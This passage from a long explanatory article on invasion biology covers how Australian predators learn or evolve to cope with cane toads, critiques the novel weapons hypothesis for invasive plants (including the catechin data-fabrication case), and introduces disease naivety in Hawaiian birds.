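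In the Kimberley gorges, by contrast, small mammals that quolls eat were detected less often after the quolls were lost. Detections of rock rats fell by 56% in El Questro Gorge and 38% in Emma Gorge. Detections of false antechinuses fell by 81% in Emma Gorge, the only gorge with enough of them to analyse. Doody and his co-authors had expected both animals to become more common.

*Invasive species-driven trophic cascades* (Radford, Woolley and colleagues, 2019) proposes that cane toads poisoned the large reptiles that had kept mammal-eating snakes in check. The study used records from people who remove snakes and lizards from homes in three northern towns, along with wildlife surveys near one of the towns, Kununurra. After toads arrived, monitors and large venomous snakes became rarer, while smaller snakes and pythons that eat mammals became more common. Small mammals near Kununurra declined.

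If this is right, toads may have helped cause the shortage of mammals that made them so dangerous to yellow-spotted monitors. It would also complicate the case for blaming cats for the recent collapse of mammals in northern Australia. Radford and colleagues point out that cats had lived alongside the mammals there for about a century before the collapse. But only Kununurra had surveys of the mammals, and matching timing at one place could be a coincidence. Northern quolls were also declining in parts of the Northern Territory before toads arrived, so toads cannot be the only cause of the region's mammal losses.

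## How have Australian predators learned and evolved to cope with cane toads?

A predator can learn to avoid cane toads only if it survives eating one. Predators rarely survive eating an adult toad, but a small toad may only make them ill, and animals often refuse a food that has made them sick. Conservationists have used this reaction to train quolls, lizards and crocodiles to avoid toads. Some predators have also evolved to refuse toads or to withstand their poison, and biologists are trying to spread these traits through breeding and gene editing.

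### Learning from a bad meal

Conditioned taste aversion is learned avoidance of a food that once made the animal ill, and one bad meal can be enough to cause it. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, note that the aversion is strongest when the food is new to the animal. Predators that have never met a toad are therefore well placed to learn from a small one, though a large one puts them in great danger.

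Whether a predator learns in time depends on the sizes of the toads around it. Suppose that a fraction p of the toads it attacks are small enough to survive, and that each survivable attack has a probability k of putting it off toads for good. Each attack then ends in learning with probability pk and in death with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the predator attacks another toad later. The chance that it learns before it dies is:

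pk / (pk + 1 − p)

Suppose, using invented figures, that k is 0.8. About 8% of predators learn in time if only 10% of toads are small, compared with 88% if 90% are small. Predators therefore have little chance to learn at the invasion front, where most toads are large. Conservationists try to make sure that a predator's first toad is small or harmless.

### Toad-trained quolls

O'Donnell and her co-authors released 62 young captive-bred northern quolls at five sites with toads in the Northern Territory in 2008 and 2009. They had trained half of the quolls by giving each one a dead toad that weighed less than 2 grams and was laced with a drug that causes nausea. Before the release, four untrained males attacked a live toad through wire mesh. One trained male bit a toad and immediately let it go, and no females attacked.

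After release, toads killed at least five of the 17 untrained males and two of the trained males. This difference alone could be due to chance, but the researchers followed the trained males for an average of 12.3 days and the untrained ones for only 2.2. Per day of tracking, toads killed untrained males about 12 times as often. That probably overstates the benefit of training, because the first days after release are the most dangerous.

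The published survival rates also need careful interpretation because they count both deaths and departures from the area as losses. The rates were 88% per day for trained males and 58% for untrained males, and at 58% fewer than one male in 200 would remain after ten days. Trained females had a daily rate of 94% and untrained females 84%, but the researchers did not confirm that toads killed any female in either group. The training therefore seems to have helped males, which are bolder, but the evidence for females is weaker.

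When 29 island quolls were released in Kakadu National Park in 2016, Jolly and colleagues did not train seven of them to avoid toads. Toads killed almost all of these seven within three days. The trained quolls lived longer, and some mated. Toads had lived in Kakadu for 13 years by then, so a quoll may not meet a small toad first even where toads are long established.

After another release in Kakadu, trained female quolls bred, and their children and grandchildren survived among toads. Cremona and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the last supper*, found this by using DNA to identify the mothers of 12 wild-born quolls. The younger quolls may have learned from small toads or from their mothers, or inherited some caution, but the DNA cannot show which. The 12 animals don't show that the population was recovering, but they do suggest that conservationists may not have to train every generation.

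### Live toads and toad sausages

Yellow-spotted monitors learned from both live toads and toad sausages, but only learning from live toads seemed to protect them in the wild. Ward-Fear, Thomas and colleagues caught 16 monitors near Kununurra in Western Australia in 2011, just as toads were arriving (*Eliciting conditioned taste aversion in lizards*). They fed eight monitors sausages made of toad meat and lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea, and gave the other eight chicken. Two days later, the sausage-fed lizards showed almost no interest in a live toad in a mesh container. One had scratched at the container 419 times in an hour before training and did not touch it afterwards.

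This aversion did not help the lizards in the wild. Within 60 days of release, toads had killed three of the eight trained monitors and four of the eight untrained ones. A lizard's interest in the caged toad after training did not predict how long it survived.

In a second trial, 120 kilometres away, researchers offered small live toads to monitors foraging in the wild. Only one of 31 untrained monitors survived beyond 110 days, compared with nine of 16 trained ones. One trained monitor was still alive after 482 days.

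Ward-Fear and her co-authors think a sausage is too unlike a toad. Monitors find much of their food by scent, but movement often triggers their attack, and a sausage does not move. Even a brief bite can be fatal, so a monitor has to recognise the toad before striking. Their explanation is plausible, but the trials also differed in location and in whether the lizards were captive. With eight lizards in each group, the sausage trial may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Quolls learned from dead toads, so live ones are not essential for every species.

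### Training whole populations

Because nobody can catch and train every monitor in northern Australia, Ward-Fear and her colleagues released thousands of toad eggs, tadpoles and young toads into waterbodies in the Kimberley's Fitzroy Valley just before the large adults arrived. Toads were about to reach the valley anyway, so the team was willing to add them to a place that conservationists want to protect from them.

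Molloy (2024), in *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads*, reports that monitor populations fell by up to 94% at sites without these "teacher toads". At sites with them, populations ended the study at 35% to 140% of their earlier size. Averages for the two groups would give a fairer measure of this apparently large benefit, because "up to 94%" describes only the worst-affected site without teacher toads, and the worst-affected site with them still lost 65% of its monitors.

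The researchers expect the benefit to last because the invading toads will breed, and later generations of monitors will learn from the young toads. If so, people need to intervene only once at each site. Monitors from these sites might also recolonise places that have lost theirs.

*Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* describes how researchers and Indigenous rangers used dead toads to train freshwater crocodiles. They removed the most poisonous parts of 2,395 toad carcasses, injected the legs with lithium chloride, and hung the carcasses just above the water in Kimberley gorges. Crocodiles ate 92% of the carcasses on the first night and 51% on the fifth. At one isolated site, they ate 76% of the chicken baits on the fifth night but only 26% of the toads, so they had not just lost their appetite.

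In Danggu Geikie Gorge, toads killed about 33% of the crocodiles in 2019 and 30% in 2020. The team put out baits there in September and October 2021 and reported that deaths immediately fell by 95%. But that figure comes from comparing the three deaths after the baiting ended in 2021 with 63 in the whole of 2020. Nine crocodiles had died earlier in 2021, which suggests deaths may already have been falling.

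The next year, 2022, gives a better comparison. Rangers found 21 dead crocodiles in the gorge, two-thirds fewer than in 2020. At Roundwater, a nearby group of pools without baits, yearly crocodile losses rose from 20% to 36% over the same period. Baiting therefore probably saved many crocodiles, but Roundwater was the only comparison site and had just 22 crocodiles.

The researchers could not follow individual crocodiles. Lithium chloride is salty, so some crocodiles may have learned to avoid salty carcasses rather than toads. The trial included no toads without the salt to check this. Still, the fall in deaths suggests that at least some crocodiles learned to avoid live toads. When the team baited Bandilngan (Windjana Gorge) again in 2022, crocodiles took most of the baits at first but lost interest faster than in 2021. Some had probably forgotten what they had learned and needed a reminder.

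### Black snakes that refuse toads

What an animal learns is lost when it dies unless its young learn it too, but an inherited trait can spread through a population. The best-known example of such evolution is the red-bellied black snake of eastern Australia. Cane Toads in Oz's *Evolution caused by cane toads* reports that about half of the black snakes from toad-free areas seized a toad in captivity, and most of those snakes died. Snakes from areas with toads refused to eat them and also tolerated the poison better.

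The snakes from areas with toads might have learned to avoid them, or become resistant through exposure to small doses of their poison. Phillips and Shine tested both possibilities in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator* (2006). They could not teach inexperienced black snakes to avoid toxic prey, and repeated small doses of toad poison did not make the snakes more resistant. They concluded that avoidance and resistance had both evolved within 23 snake generations of the toads' arrival in Australia. This is good evidence, although snakes that fail to learn in a laboratory might still learn in the wild.

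Snakes' bodies have changed too. In *Adapting to an invasive species* (2004), Phillips and Shine measured museum specimens of four species. In black snakes and common tree snakes, two species that toads can easily kill, populations that had lived with toads for longer had longer bodies and smaller heads for their size. Both changes make a snake less likely to swallow a fatal dose.

The other two species were keelbacks, which resist the poison, and swamp snakes, whose heads are already too small to swallow a large toad. Neither changed consistently, so a general cause, such as a warmer climate, is less likely to explain the changes in the other snakes. But food can affect how a snake grows, so museum specimens alone cannot show that the change was inherited.

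Monitors seem to have adjusted differently. According to *Choose your meals carefully*, they can live alongside toads because they recognise and refuse to eat them, not because they have become more resistant or changed body shape. Rainbowfish may have evolved to learn better in response to toads. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* reports that rainbowfish from waters with toads are better at learning to avoid unpleasant prey than those from waters without toads.

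### Why evolution may come too late

Biologists use the breeder's equation to estimate how much a trait will change in one generation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the trait's average among the animals that breed minus its average in the whole population before selection. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between individuals due to genetic differences that parents reliably pass on, and ranges from 0 to 1. R is the resulting change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

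Suppose, with invented figures, that the average snake in a population can survive 10 units of toad poison, and that the snakes that live long enough to breed can survive 12 on average. The selection differential (S) is then 2 units. If heritability (h²) is 0.3, the response to selection (R = h²S) is 0.6 units, so the next generation can survive 10.6 units on average. If S and h² stay the same, the average will reach 16 units, the amount in a typical local toad, after ten generations.

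The snakes may die out before ten generations pass. If toads kill 80% of them before they breed, and each survivor leaves two young, the population shrinks by 60% per generation. After seven generations, fewer than two snakes remain, and the average snake can still survive only 14.2 units. This example is too pessimistic, because fewer snakes would die as their resistance improved. But strong selection is still dangerous, because the deaths that speed up evolution also shrink the population.

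Selection cannot help a population if every animal in it attacks toads, or if all have the same vulnerable sodium-potassium pump. The heritability (h²) of that trait is then zero, so the response to selection (R) is also zero, however many animals die. Phillips, Brown and Shine (2004) argue in *Assessing the potential for an evolutionary response to rapid environmental change* that species able to adapt are more likely to persist.

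Northern quolls have little time to adapt. They breed once a year and many males die after their first breeding season, so a population depends heavily on each year's young. Yet some populations survive the arrival of toads. In the Artesian Range in the Kimberley, Australian Wildlife Conservancy found that quoll numbers fell by 73% across eight sites, but quolls were still present at most survey sites in the 2022–23 wet season. The organisation hopes that the survivors include quolls that avoid toads and that they will pass this trait on, but survival alone does not show either.

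### Breeding quolls that avoid toads

Conservationists could help a population that lacks a useful inherited trait by bringing in animals that have it. Biologists call this targeted gene flow. For quolls, it can work only if avoiding toads is at least partly inherited.

Kelly and Phillips (2019), in *Targeted gene flow and rapid adaptation in an endangered marsupial*, tested whether quolls inherit an aversion to toads. They bred captive quolls from a part of Queensland where some quolls had survived alongside toads, and from a toad-free island in the Northern Territory. They raised the young in identical conditions and offered them a toad's leg. Young quolls with two Queensland parents were much less likely to eat it than those with two island parents. Those with one parent from each population responded much like those with two Queensland parents.

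The shared conditions make it unlikely that experience caused the difference. The result for mixed offspring suggests that the trait may be dominant, meaning one copy of the relevant gene, from either parent, is enough. A dominant trait can help a population quickly. For example, if a single dominant version of a gene made quolls avoid toads, and 20% of the copies of that gene in a population were this version, 36% of the young would avoid toads under random mating. But nobody has identified such a gene, and a severed leg does not look or move like a live toad.

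In May 2017, Kelly, Phillips and Chris Jolly released 54 quolls on Indian Island, off the Northern Territory, where toads already lived. Scientific American's *Speeding Up Evolution to Save an Australian Marsupial from Toxic Toads* (2018) reports that the group included Queensland quolls, inexperienced Northern Territory quolls and crosses between them. By April 2018 the researchers estimated that only 16 remained, although these included young that seemed to avoid toads.

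Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No outbreeding depression in a trial of targeted gene flow*, report that the share of DNA from toad-avoiding Queensland quolls rose from 29.4% in the animals released on an island to 40.2% in the first generation born there. We would expect this rise if toads killed more of the quolls that didn't avoid them. But with so few animals, the share could also have risen by chance or because Queensland quolls had some other advantage.

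The trial also tested whether crossing distant populations produces unhealthy young, a problem called outbreeding depression. The researchers found no sign of it, and some first-generation crosses seemed unusually vigorous. But the population shrank substantially over two years because of toads, a fire, a cyclone, predators and poor breeding. The trial therefore did not show that interbreeding can save a population, though it did show that the two kinds of quoll can interbreed in the wild.

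Kelly and colleagues argue that an established quoll population would be less likely to run into these problems. If Queensland quolls joined such a population before toads arrived, the useful genes would have time to spread among many animals. In 2018, Kelly and Phillips were seeking permission to try this in Western Australia.

A broader genetic survey, *Population genomics of a predatory mammal reveals patterns of decline*, identifies parts of the quoll's DNA where genetic variants are associated with the presence of toads. These parts may contain genes that help quolls survive. However, quoll populations also differ genetically between regions for reasons unrelated to toads, so an association does not show what a gene does.

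### Editing the sodium-potassium pump

A quoll that usually avoids toads can still die if it attacks one by mistake, but resistance to the poison could protect it. *Cane toad toxin resistance*, from the Frankenberg Lab at the University of Melbourne, describes a plan to give northern quolls the kind of sodium-potassium pump that protects toads' predators on other continents.

The team began with the fat-tailed dunnart, a small relative of the quoll whose cells are easier to grow. Academic Jobs, a higher-education website, reports that in 2024 the team edited the part of the dunnart's pump that makes the animal vulnerable. The edited cells survived concentrations of bufalin, one of the toad's poisons, 45 times higher than unedited cells could. The website attributes this figure to the team's preprint, which would be stronger evidence than this secondhand report.

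The Melbourne team, which works with the US biotechnology company Colossal Biosciences, has since used a simpler edit. Colossal's *The Colossal Steps Toward Engineering Immunity* (2025) reports that changing a single letter of DNA made marsupial cells more than 6,000 times as resistant to toad toxin. The figure is plausible, because it is only about twice the difference Ujvari and colleagues found between the pumps of vulnerable and resistant monitor lizards.

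By April 2026, the researchers had made the change in northern quoll cells. Colossal Biosciences reports that the edited cells were fully resistant to the poison that killed unedited cells. The announcement does not give the dose, so "fully" is hard to interpret. The company's foundation also pays for the project, so the claim needs support from published data.

Experiments on cells in a dish also can't show whether an edited quoll would be healthy. Animals need the pump throughout their bodies, including in the heart, and a change that blocks the poison might make the pump work less well. This drawback might explain why the ancestors of Australia's monitors lost their resistance, although they may have lost it only because natural selection no longer favored it.

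The team is now testing in vitro fertilisation in dunnarts before trying it in quolls. In April 2026, Colossal expected the first edited quoll young in about a year. The company predicts that the species will die out within a decade unless people intervene, although some quoll populations in Queensland already live alongside toads. Edited quolls would still have to survive fires and dingoes, and breed with enough wild quolls to spread the resistance gene.

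## Do invasive plants win with chemicals their neighbours have never met?

Cane toads killed Australian predators that had no defence against their poison. Some introduced plants may harm native plants similarly, by releasing chemicals that the natives have never encountered. The most debated examples are two knapweeds, thistle-like plants from Eurasia that crowd out grasses in western North America but seldom dominate where they come from. A university later concluded that a researcher had fabricated data at a laboratory that produced some of the evidence.

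### The novel weapons hypothesis

The usual explanation for a plant becoming more abundant abroad is that it has escaped the insects and diseases that attacked it at home. Callaway and Ridenour (2004), in *Novel weapons*, doubted that this was a full explanation. People had released 13 species of insect in the United States to control spotted knapweed, without success.

Callaway and Ridenour proposed that some invaders release chemicals that strongly inhibit plants or soil microbes in the new range but have little effect on the invader's old neighbours, which have evolved to tolerate them. The chemicals may have evolved for purposes other than poisoning plants, such as taking up phosphorus or protecting the roots from microbes, and may harm only plants that haven't evolved to tolerate them.

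The novel weapons hypothesis makes the distinctive prediction that the same chemical should harm plants in the invader's new range more than plants that share a history with the invader. Showing that an introduced plant poisons natives isn't enough, because it might poison its old neighbours just as badly. Researchers have made three kinds of comparison, and only one tests this prediction directly.

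| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Introduced plants and native plants, tested on the same native species | Introduced plants do more chemical harm |
| One introduced plant, tested on species from its new range and its old range | Plants without a shared history are more vulnerable |
| Introduced and home populations of one plant, tested on the same species | The plant has changed since people introduced it |

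The hypothesis also seems to imply that an invader with a novel weapon should spread quickly from the start, but many invaders stay scarce for years first. Callaway and Ridenour accepted this but noted that such delays can have many other causes. The speed of an invasion is therefore a poor test of the hypothesis.

### Diffuse knapweed and its old neighbours

Callaway and Aschehoug (2000), in *Invasive plants versus their new and old neighbors*, directly compared diffuse knapweed's old neighbours with new ones. They collected seeds of knapweed and of the grasses that grow beside it in its native Caucasus, then grew the knapweed with these grasses and with closely related grasses from North America. Using related species made it less likely that the two groups of grasses would differ for reasons unrelated to their history with knapweed.

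The knapweed suppressed the North American grasses about 70% more than the Caucasian ones. This difference is relative, so if the knapweed reduced the growth of Caucasian grasses by 40%, it would reduce that of North American grasses by about 68%.

To test whether chemicals were responsible, Callaway and Aschehoug mixed activated carbon into some of the sand. Activated carbon binds many organic molecules, so it should remove much of what the roots release. The carbon sharply reduced the harm to the North American grasses but not to the Caucasian ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

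Diffuse knapweed also made it harder for the North American grasses to take up phosphorus, and the carbon did not change this. The knapweed may therefore have had an advantage in competing for nutrients as well as a chemical one.

Similar tests with spotted knapweed gave mixed results. *Novel weapons and invasion* (2009) reports that in one experiment the plant competed much more strongly against North American species than against related Romanian ones. In a second experiment, with species from a wider range of sites, it harmed the European plants slightly more. The choice of test species can evidently reverse the result, so the original comparison needs repeating with many more species.

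### The rise and fall of catechin

A living knapweed plant can harm its neighbours in many ways, so researchers tried to identify the chemical responsible. In 2002, Harsh Bais, Jorge Vivanco and others at Colorado State University reported that the roots of spotted knapweed release catechin. Catechin exists in two mirror-image forms, and the team identified one of them, (−)-catechin, as the form that poisons plants.

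Bais, Vepachedu and colleagues then reported in *Allelopathy and exotic plant invasion* (2003) that (−)-catechin inhibited native plants in field soil at natural concentrations and set off a chain of chemical signals that killed the roots of susceptible species. Callaway, a co-author of the paper, wrote with Ridenour that European grasses resisted the chemical better than North American grasses of the same genus. Spotted knapweed covered more than 2.8 million hectares of the United States, so the finding attracted wide attention, and a company licensed one of the chemicals as a herbicide.

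*New techniques and findings in the study of a candidate allelochemical* (2005) reports that individual plants produced up to 100 times less catechin than other researchers had previously claimed. After analysing field soil, Blair, Nissen and Brunk also questioned catechin's importance in *A Lack of Evidence for an Ecological Role of the Putative Allelochemical* (2006).

In the largest survey, *Concentrations of the allelochemical (±)-catechin in Centaurea maculosa soils* (2007), Perry, Thelen and colleagues, including Callaway and Vivanco, tested 402 soil samples from 11 sites. They visited one site on seven dates, another on two and the rest once, for a total of 18 visits. They detected catechin on only one visit, when every sample contained it, at an average of 650 micrograms per gram of soil.

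They also found large amounts of catechin in some blanks, samples that should contain none, and discarded the data from those periods. Earlier studies had not used blanks, so contamination could have produced their high readings.

In 2009, Vivanco and Tiffany Weir retracted *Intraspecific and Interspecific Interactions Mediated by a Phytotoxin, (-)-Catechin*, another paper on catechin that they had written with Bais. According to the retraction notice, some of the laboratory's catechin contained 2,4-D, a synthetic weedkiller. Because this could have killed the test plants, the notice calls the toxicity results "meaningless".

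The US National Science Foundation, which had funded some of the research, asked the university to investigate. The foundation's inspector general describes the outcome in a *Closeout Memorandum* and an attached report from 2014. In a blind test, the laboratory had reported catechin in two samples that contained none, while another laboratory measured every sample correctly. The university concluded that a postdoctoral researcher had intentionally fabricated data, and that his supervisor had recklessly kept using the data despite mounting evidence against it.

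The report leaves out names, but Retraction Watch's *NSF investigation of high-profile plant retractions ends in two debarments* (2015) identified the two as Bais and Vivanco by matching the report's text to their published corrections. The foundation barred both from federal funding, then shortened the bans on appeal. Bais denied all the allegations and said about 20 other publications had shown that knapweed releases catechin and that catechin is toxic. Vivanco said he had cooperated fully and that the retractions were a matter of fact.

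The 2003 paper was corrected in 2010 but not retracted. According to the inspector general, the correction did not mention that the researchers had used a cheaper mixture of both forms of catechin instead of the pure (−)-catechin they had reported. The omission matters because later work showed that the other form is also toxic to plants. By January 2014, other researchers had cited the paper in 394 publications. *Understanding the Influence of Secondary Metabolites in Plant Invasion Strategies* (2024) still calls the findings "compelling evidence" that catechin displaces native plants.

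The investigation also affects the evidence on diffuse knapweed. In 2004, the same laboratory reported that this plant releases a different toxin, 8-hydroxyquinoline, which suppressed North American plants about 30% more than Caucasian ones. One of the unnamed chemicals in the inspector general's report fits this description, and the university concluded that the data on it were also fabricated. Carbon dating showed that a supposed plant extract came from petrochemicals. These findings do not undermine Callaway and Aschehoug's 2000 experiment, which used living knapweed and did not depend on identifying a toxin.

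### What remains of the catechin claim

Catechin can poison plants, even if knapweed rarely releases much of it. In *Phytotoxic Effects of (±)-Catechin In vitro, in Soil, and in the Field* (2008), Pollock, Callaway and Holben agreed that early studies had greatly overestimated the amounts in soil. But they found that low doses inhibited a native North American grass in soil from Montana and Romania, and that catechin reduced plant growth in the field.

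Catechin's effect depended heavily on the soil. In one experiment, researchers added enough catechin to Indian soil to reach 400 micrograms per gram. Only 60 micrograms per gram remained within an hour and about 4 after two days, and bamboo seeds planted at that point grew normally. Repeated small doses did inhibit bamboo. A plant that releases catechin in bursts could therefore harm its neighbours even if soil surveys usually miss the chemical.

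This makes the hypothesis hard to rule out, but it is not evidence that such bursts are common enough to explain the invasion. In *The case against (-)-catechin involvement in allelopathy of Centaurea stoebe*, Duke, Dayan and colleagues (2009) point out that researchers have to show that a poison moves through the soil from one plant to another. Blair and Hufbauer (2009) concluded that catechin was probably not driving the invasion and recommended looking for other toxins in the plant.

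Spotted knapweed may still benefit from having unfamiliar neighbours. *Escape from competition* (2011) reports identical field experiments in Europe and Montana. Neighbouring plants greatly reduced the knapweed's growth and reproduction in Europe, but had no significant effect in Montana. Chemicals could explain this, but so could differences in soil, climate or the neighbours' competitive ability.

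### How carbon and leachates mislead

Activated carbon can make a plant look poisoned when it isn't, because carbon can make more nutrients available as well as remove toxins. Suppose a native grass grows to 10 grams alone and 4 grams beside an invader that releases no toxins. If carbon increases growth by half in both cases, the grass reaches 15 grams alone and 6 grams beside the invader. A researcher who looked only at the plants grown together would find that carbon made the grass 50% larger and might conclude that it had removed a poison. But the invader reduces the grass's growth by 60% with or without carbon.

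This weakens the evidence from Ridenour and Callaway's (2001) experiment in *The relative importance of allelopathy in interference*. A native grass beside spotted knapweed grew 85% larger with carbon than without it. Interpreting this difference requires knowing how much carbon helps the grass when it grows alone. Even with carbon, the knapweed outperformed the grass, so chemicals could explain only part of its advantage.

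Callaway and Aschehoug's result is harder to dismiss, because carbon helped the North American grasses but not the Caucasian ones. Extra nutrients would explain this only if the two groups responded to them differently. But carbon can also change which microbes live in the soil, which might affect some grasses more than others.

In leachate tests, researchers soak leaves or other plant material in water, often for about a day, and apply the liquid to seeds or seedlings. Many use dishes or artificial growing media instead of natural soil. *Taking Ecological Function Seriously* (2009) argues that such tests are not enough to show allelopathy, because soil particles bind many chemicals and microbes break them down.

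The doses may also be unrealistically high. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of allelopathy on plant performance*, found that plant performance typically fell by 50% in experiments that mixed dead or fresh plant material into soil. In nature, between 43 and 884 grams of litter fall per square metre. Even the largest amount, spread through the top 10 centimetres of soil, makes up only about 0.6% of the soil's weight. They predicted that these natural amounts would reduce plant performance by between 3% and 31%.

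### The average effect of introduced plants

Zhang and colleagues also made the broadest comparison of allelopathy experiments, pooling 16,810 measurements from 384 studies. They found that one plant's chemicals reduced another's performance by an average of 25%, with a 95% range of about 5% to 39%.

In leachate experiments, native plants' performance fell by about 36% with leachates from introduced species that had established wild populations, and by 26% with leachates from other natives. The difference only just reached statistical significance. When results from all seven experimental methods were combined, it made no detectable difference whether the plant producing the chemicals was native or introduced.

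Other results in the same data fit the novel weapons hypothesis poorly. If unfamiliarity makes a chemical harmful, native plants' chemicals should also be especially harmful to introduced species. But native leachates reduced the performance of established introduced plants by 25%, almost exactly as much as they reduced the performance of other natives. Introduced plants also harmed each other less than natives did, by about 16%, even though most introduced species from different regions share no history.

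These results could be reconciled with the hypothesis if introduced plants that cannot tolerate native plants' chemicals fail to establish. The established ones would then be unusually tolerant. This is the survivorship problem again, this time among introduced plants. The data cannot show whether this happened.

The harm also faded with time. In experiments longer than 89 days, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. A temporary setback could still matter in nature, because a seedling that starts late may never catch up with a neighbour that already shades it. But Zhang and colleagues found only 16 studies in outdoor or natural conditions, too few to show how often this happens. They also found signs that small studies with no harmful effect were less likely to be published, which would inflate the averages.

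*Meta-analytic evidence that allelopathy may increase the success and impact of invasive grasses* (Singh and Daehler, 2023) pooled 524 measurements from 23 studies and found a clearer difference among grasses. Introduced grasses reduced the growth or germination of native plants by 24%, compared with 13% for native grasses. (The abstract gives 22% and 11%.) As in the larger analysis, native grasses did no extra harm to introduced plants.

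This support is only partly independent, because Singh and Daehler took some of their studies from Zhang and colleagues' collection. They also searched for research on invasions, and ecologists may choose to study an invasive grass because they already suspect it is toxic.

Both meta-analyses compare introduced plants with native ones, so neither tests the distinctive prediction that a plant's chemicals harm new neighbours more than old ones. Zhang and colleagues excluded the species pairs in five studies, including Callaway and Aschehoug's, that tested introduced plants on species from their home range, because these pairs did not fit their categories of native and introduced. The pooled results suggest that introduced plants may do more chemical harm to natives, but they are not evidence that this is because the natives have never met the chemicals.

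### Garlic mustard and soil fungi

An invader can also harm native plants by poisoning organisms they depend on. Many plants rely on mycorrhizal fungi, which grow in their roots and supply them with phosphorus and other nutrients in return for sugars. Garlic mustard, a European herb that has invaded North American forests, does not form this partnership, so it can release chemicals that kill the fungi without losing a source of nutrients.

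Callaway and Ridenour cite research from 2001 that found garlic mustard harmful to these fungi in North American soil. In 2006, Stinson and others found that garlic mustard suppressed native tree seedlings by disrupting their partnership with the fungi. Plants that depend most on the fungi should suffer most, whether or not the chemicals are directly toxic to the plants.

To test whether unfamiliarity matters, Callaway, Cipollini and colleagues (2008) also examined the fungi in Europe. *Novel weapons: invasive plant suppresses fungal mutualists in America but not in its native Europe* reports that the North American fungi were more vulnerable than the European ones. This may be the best support for the novel weapons hypothesis outside the knapweeds, and it involves naive fungi more than naive plants.

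Garlic mustard's direct effects on plants are less consistent. In 2004, Prati and Bossdorf tested it on the seeds of two closely related woodland herbs, one American and one European. Garlic mustard from North America greatly reduced the germination of the American species but did not affect the European one, as the hypothesis predicts. But garlic mustard from Europe reduced the germination of both species by similar amounts. If the European herb had evolved to tolerate garlic mustard's chemicals, it should have withstood the European plants too.

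### Do the weapons grow stronger or weaker?

Callaway and Ridenour also predicted that novel weapons would evolve. If a toxin works better against new neighbours than against old ones, individuals that release more of it should leave more offspring in the new range. Introduced populations would then become more toxic than the populations they came from.

Their own evidence for this was that the soil around knapweeds contained about twice as much catechin or 8-hydroxyquinoline in North America as in Europe. These measurements came from the Colorado laboratory, so they are no longer reliable. In other comparisons of spotted knapweed, *No evidence for trade-offs* reports that American plants compete better than European ones, but *Novel weapons and invasion* reports no difference in an experiment with many populations.

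Better evidence comes from *Chromolaena odorata*, a tropical American shrub that has invaded much of Asia and Africa. Zheng, Feng and colleagues grew plants from its native and introduced ranges in the same conditions (*Integrating novel chemical weapons and evolutionarily increased competitive ability*, 2015). Plants from the introduced range competed better, although they were no larger, and produced more odoratin, a toxin known only from this species. The shrub's chemicals also did more harm to plants native to China than to plants native to Mexico.

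Because the plants grew in the same conditions, the difference in odoratin appears to be inherited. But the first plants to reach Asia may already have been unusually toxic. Odoratin also protects the shrub from enemies in the soil, so selection could have favoured it for that reason rather than for harming competitors.

A weapon may also lose its value as an invasion proceeds. Suppose that making a toxin costs a plant a fraction c of its seeds, and that poisoning its neighbours would increase its seeds by a fraction b if all of them were vulnerable. If only a share p of the neighbours are vulnerable, selection favours the toxin roughly when:

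pb > c

With invented values of 10% for b and 4% for c, the toxin gives the invader a net benefit only while more than 40% of its neighbours are vulnerable. At first, the invader is surrounded by natives, most of them vulnerable. Once it dominates, most of its neighbours are its own species and can tolerate the toxin. The share of vulnerable neighbours also falls if the surviving natives evolve resistance.

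Garlic mustard seems to follow this pattern. *Evolutionary limits ameliorate the negative impact of an invasive plant* (Lankau, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2009) compared North American populations that differed in age by more than 50 years. Older populations produced less toxin and did less harm to native plants. The study did not follow the same populations over time, so differences between the sites could explain some of the decline.

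Native species may be adapting too. In *Coevolution between invasive and native plants driven by chemical competition and soil biota* (2012), Lankau found that clearweed, a native herb, tolerated garlic mustard better if it came from places where the invader was more toxic. He had earlier found that soil microbes partly recovered at sites with a long history of invasion. This recovery could help other plants as well, since microbes could break down the toxins and fungi could again supply nutrients.

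Some ecologists now doubt that garlic mustard is as harmful as its reputation suggests. Blossey, Nuzzo and colleagues (2021), in *Residence time determines invasiveness and performance of garlic mustard*, followed populations in eastern North America and found that they grew at first but later shrank at most sites. This was probably because garlic mustard grew worse in soil it had already occupied, rather than because its toxins changed. Introduced earthworms and abundant deer also damage native plants in these forests, and garlic mustard often spreads in places they have already disturbed. Removing it may therefore do little for native plants unless managers also deal with deer and earthworms.

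## What happens when hosts meet a disease they have no history with?

A new disease can harm animals for the same reason an unfamiliar toxin harms plants, because their ancestors never had to survive it. Immunological naivety is the lack of an effective defence against a pathogen, such as a virus, fungus or parasite, that the host has not encountered before. The term can describe an individual or a species. Any young bird is naive to malaria until its first infection, and if it survives, its immune system usually controls later infections better. A species is naive if its ancestors never encountered the disease, and its members often die of their first infection, before they can acquire immunity.

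A bandicoot that smells a fox can decide whether to flee, but a bird cannot sense the parasites in a mosquito's saliva. There are exceptions. McMahon and others found in 2014 that oak toads learned to avoid a deadly fungus after recovering from it. Most hosts, however, have to rely on resistance, which limits the infection, or tolerance, which limits the damage. If health declines in proportion to the number of parasites, the difference is easy to write down:

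W = W₀ − bL

W is the infected animal's health, W₀ is its health without the infection, L is the number of parasites it carries, and b is the damage each parasite does. Resistance lowers L and tolerance lowers b. Halving either one halves the total damage, but only resistance leaves the animal with fewer parasites to pass on.

### How malaria reached Hawaii's birds

Avian malaria needs both a parasite and a mosquito to carry it, and people brought the two to Hawaii separately. The southern house mosquito came by ship in 1826. According to *Transcriptome assembly and differential gene expression of the invasive avian malaria parasite*, nobody found malaria parasites in native birds until the late 1930s. The parasite probably arrived in introduced birds. The Hawaiian honeycreepers, a group of more than 50 species descended from one finch-like ancestor, had evolved for millions of years without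 the parasite.

The timing of the declines does not fit malaria perfectly. *Genetic structure along an elevational gradient in Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports that honeycreepers had become extremely rare below 900 metres by the late 1800s, even in forests that seemed undisturbed. The malaria parasite may have been present for decades before anyone noticed it, but mosquitoes also spread avian pox, a virus that may have caused many of the early losses.

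The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Population enhancement* counts 23 honeycreeper extinctions since mosquitoes arrived. Of 56 known species, 39 have died out, so about 16 must have disappeared before mosquitoes could infect them.

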